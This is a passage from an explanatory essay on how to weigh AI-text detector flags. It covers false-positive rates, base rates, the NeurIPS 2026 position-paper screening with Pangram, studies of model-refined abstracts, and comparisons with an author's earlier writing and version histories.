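The probability that a flagged document is AI-generated depends much less on the detector's sensitivity than on its false-positive rate. If the sensitivity were 20.2%, as Pangram's is for Muse-Glimmer, instead of 95%, the 99.8% in the first row would fall only to 99.1%. The 23 detectors together catch almost every rewrite, but their combined false-positive rate is 11.9%, so a flag would leave the probability at about 48%.

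The false-positive rate has to come from the same detector, at the same threshold, on human writing similar to the document. *PNAS* abstracts are short, polished and written by professional scientists, so their 0.02% rate may not apply to a first-year student's essay. The 4.5% rate would be equally wrong for the essay, because it comes from a different detector and a different kind of text. The best sample would be pre-2023 essays from the same course, on similar questions and of similar length.

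Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on academic writing by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. The same edits raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others, although the author and the content had not changed. An investigator therefore can't assume that a polished manuscript is more or less likely to be falsely flagged without testing the detector on similar manuscripts.

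The probability before the flag is harder to establish. An estimate of how common machine text is in the collection is a reasonable starting point, and other evidence can raise or lower it. That evidence should be independent of the style the detector measures. If a teacher checks an essay because it sounds like ChatGPT, raises the starting probability for that reason, and then adds the detector's flag, the teacher has counted the same wording twice.

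The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes (NeurIPS, 2026). Its organizers applied the detector Pangram to individual papers, and tested it on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT's release. Pangram divides each paper into sections of 250 to 350 words, and it flagged fewer than half of the sections in each of the 159 papers.

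A result of zero in 159 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.9%, or about 18 of the track's 969 submissions. The organizers also relied on larger tests by others, which had found rates below 0.1%. They then switched to sections of about 100 words so that the scores would reflect AI use more precisely. They rejected 178 papers outright and requested evidence of how another 123 had been written.

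A score of 90% or more was enough for rejection, but the threshold fell to 50% if the authors had denied using AI or had made no declaration. A false declaration is a good reason for a penalty once other evidence has shown it to be false. But people who truthfully said they used no AI faced a lower threshold than those who admitted using it. It is somewhat reassuring that none of the old FAccT papers reached 50% on the original setting.

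### Human writing that a model has edited

All of these calculations treat a document as either human or machine-written. Old abstracts also make it possible to test the cases in between, because a researcher can start from text that is certainly human and have a model edit it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, did this with 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the editing, and also collected 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025 whose history they did not know. Some of the results were:

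| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts after the model refined them | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| New abstracts that the model wrote from the 2013–2015 articles | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |

People did the research and wrote the original version of every refined abstract, yet Pangram flagged almost two-thirds of the refined versions. Karr and colleagues call this refinement light editing and compare it to the help that many institutions permit. However, the prompt asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. A request to correct only the grammar would probably change less.

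The NeurIPS organizers tested narrower requests. They took a passage of about 100 words from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 correct only the spelling and grammar, or only polish individual sentences. Pangram flagged none of the results. Ten passages are too few to rule out a flag rate of 26%, but if the true rate were 64%, zero flags in ten passages would occur only about once in 30,000 trials. The difference in instructions is the most likely explanation, although the two studies also used different models, passage lengths and versions of Pangram.

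A flag can therefore be good evidence that a model changed the wording but poor evidence that it wrote the document from scratch. Suppose that, of 100 abstracts, a model wrote 10 and refined 30, while people wrote the other 60 without help. At the rates in the table, Pangram would flag about 10 of the abstracts the model wrote, 19 of those it refined and none of the rest. The model would have worked on all 29 flagged abstracts but written only about a third of them. Whether the other flagged abstracts broke a rule depends on whether the rule allows a model to refine a person's writing.

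The newer abstracts are harder to interpret because some of their authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of them in chemistry, 9.6% in computer science, 24.1% in political science and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues describe this variation as uneven behavior by the detectors. They found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher.

Ordinary differences in style between fields are unlikely to explain why Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts. If they did, it should have flagged about 20 of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged none. The rise could come from greater use of AI in theology or from a recent change in how theologians write. For a theologian whose 2024 abstract was flagged, the older sample shows only that the false-positive rate for theology abstracts was below about 4% in 2013 to 2015.

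### Comparing people with their own earlier writing

A baseline from many writers can be misleading about a person with unusual habits, and some people's writing resembled chatbot output before chatbots existed. An alternative is to compare the document with the same person's writing from before the cut-off date, which shows their usual punctuation, vocabulary, sentence length and command of English.

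Wikipedia's guide recommends comparing an editor's current writing with their older writing. An editor whose grammar suddenly becomes flawless may have used AI, especially if the earlier writing dates from before November 2022. An editor who still uses bold text and lists as they did before chatbots is less likely to have used AI. The guide also lists perfect grammar among the ineffective signs of AI use. This is consistent with its advice about sudden changes, because many people write without errors, but fewer go from frequent errors to none between one edit and the next.

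The guide also suggests checking how an editor's style changes over several years. If an editor relies on chatbots, their edits will often resemble 2023 chatbot output in 2023 and 2025 chatbot output in 2025. Practice is unlikely to change a person's writing in step with new models, so this pattern is better evidence than a single difference between old and new writing. Checking for it requires dated writing from every year in between, which most schools, unlike Wikipedia, do not keep.

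Several ordinary changes can look like a switch to AI:

- **Genre.** A person's old forum posts and new cover letter will differ in tone, sentence length and vocabulary whoever wrote the letter.
- **Age and practice.** In December 2026, writing from before ChatGPT is at least four years old. For an 18-year-old student, that means schoolwork from about age 14, and most people's writing changes a great deal between those ages.
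- **Editing.** A grammar checker, a professional editor or a helpful friend can remove the errors that made earlier work recognizable. In the study by Park and colleagues, professional editing was enough to change detector scores.

Few people have enough old writing to establish how much their style normally varies. Suppose that a student's five old essays average 18 words per sentence, with a standard deviation of 2 between essays. If these averages follow a bell curve, the range that should contain a new essay 99% of the time is:

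mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

Here *n* is the number of old essays, and *t* is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. For five essays, *t* is 4.60, so the range runs from about 8 to 28 words per sentence. Nearly any essay would fall within it, including one written by a chatbot. With 30 old essays, the range narrows to 12 to 24 words.

Measuring more features makes the comparison more sensitive but also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of 20 unrelated features has a 1% chance of falling outside its normal range, an essay written without AI has an 18% chance of looking abnormal on at least one.

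Authorship verification can help when a person has few old essays, because it learns from many people how much one writer's texts usually differ. A classifier compares a disputed text with a person's known texts and estimates whether that person wrote it. Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues tested this with student writing from before ChatGPT in *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (2025). They combined each student's known texts into a profile, then compared it with either another text by that student or GPT-4's answer to a question from the same assignment. They also had GPT-4 imitate the students' styles.

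Oliveira and colleagues report that the classifier could identify differences between the students' writing and the machine text. This supports the basic idea, but the two sets of texts from the University of Melbourne provided only 20 and 18 test comparisons. If about ten of the 20 involved a student's own text, classifying all ten correctly would still be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%.

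One of the Melbourne sets also avoided most of the changes that make a personal baseline less reliable. It came from 46 students who each answered up to six questions in two timed blocks of 20 and 30 minutes, so a student's texts were close in age and written under similar conditions. The other set was more realistic, with 20 students who wrote a statement of objectives in class, then an ethics analysis, a reflective report and an account of their contributions on their own time. But its texts still came from a single academic year, so they can't show how well a profile from 2021 fits the same person in 2026.

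Research on imitation suggests that a chatbot doesn't easily defeat this method. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested four ways of having models imitate the writing of 50 people, producing 1,000 texts. A program for recognizing authorship could usually tell which machine texts imitated the same person, with an AUC of 0.918. It was much worse at matching those texts to the person's real writing, with an AUC of 0.632. The models had given each person a distinct style, but not one very close to the person's own.

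*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggle to imitate the everyday writing of ordinary people. It checked the imitations in four ways: whether a classifier attributed them to the right author, whether an authorship test matched them to the author's real texts, how far their style was from the author's average, and whether GPTZero identified them as AI-generated.

These results concern how often a personal baseline would catch machine text. For an accusation, it matters more how often a person's unaided writing in a new genre, several years later, fails to match their old samples. Researchers could measure this with writing from before 2022, for example by comparing people's school essays from 2012 with their professional reports from 2018. Any mismatch would be a false positive, because no chatbot could have caused it.

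Even a real mismatch shows only that the disputed text differs from the person's known work. A parent, a paid ghostwriter or a heavy-handed editor could cause the same mismatch as a chatbot. An investigator who suspects AI still needs evidence that the text resembles machine writing, and some of that evidence may be the same features that caused the mismatch.

Earlier drafts of the document avoid many of these problems, since they have the same author, subject and genre and are only days or weeks older. NeurIPS asked for an online version history of each of the 123 doubtful papers. Authors had to identify a version from before they used AI, another from just after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no substantive content and that people had checked its changes. Such a history can clear an author even if the detector correctly flagged the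 final text, as long as the author worked in a program that saved earlier versions.
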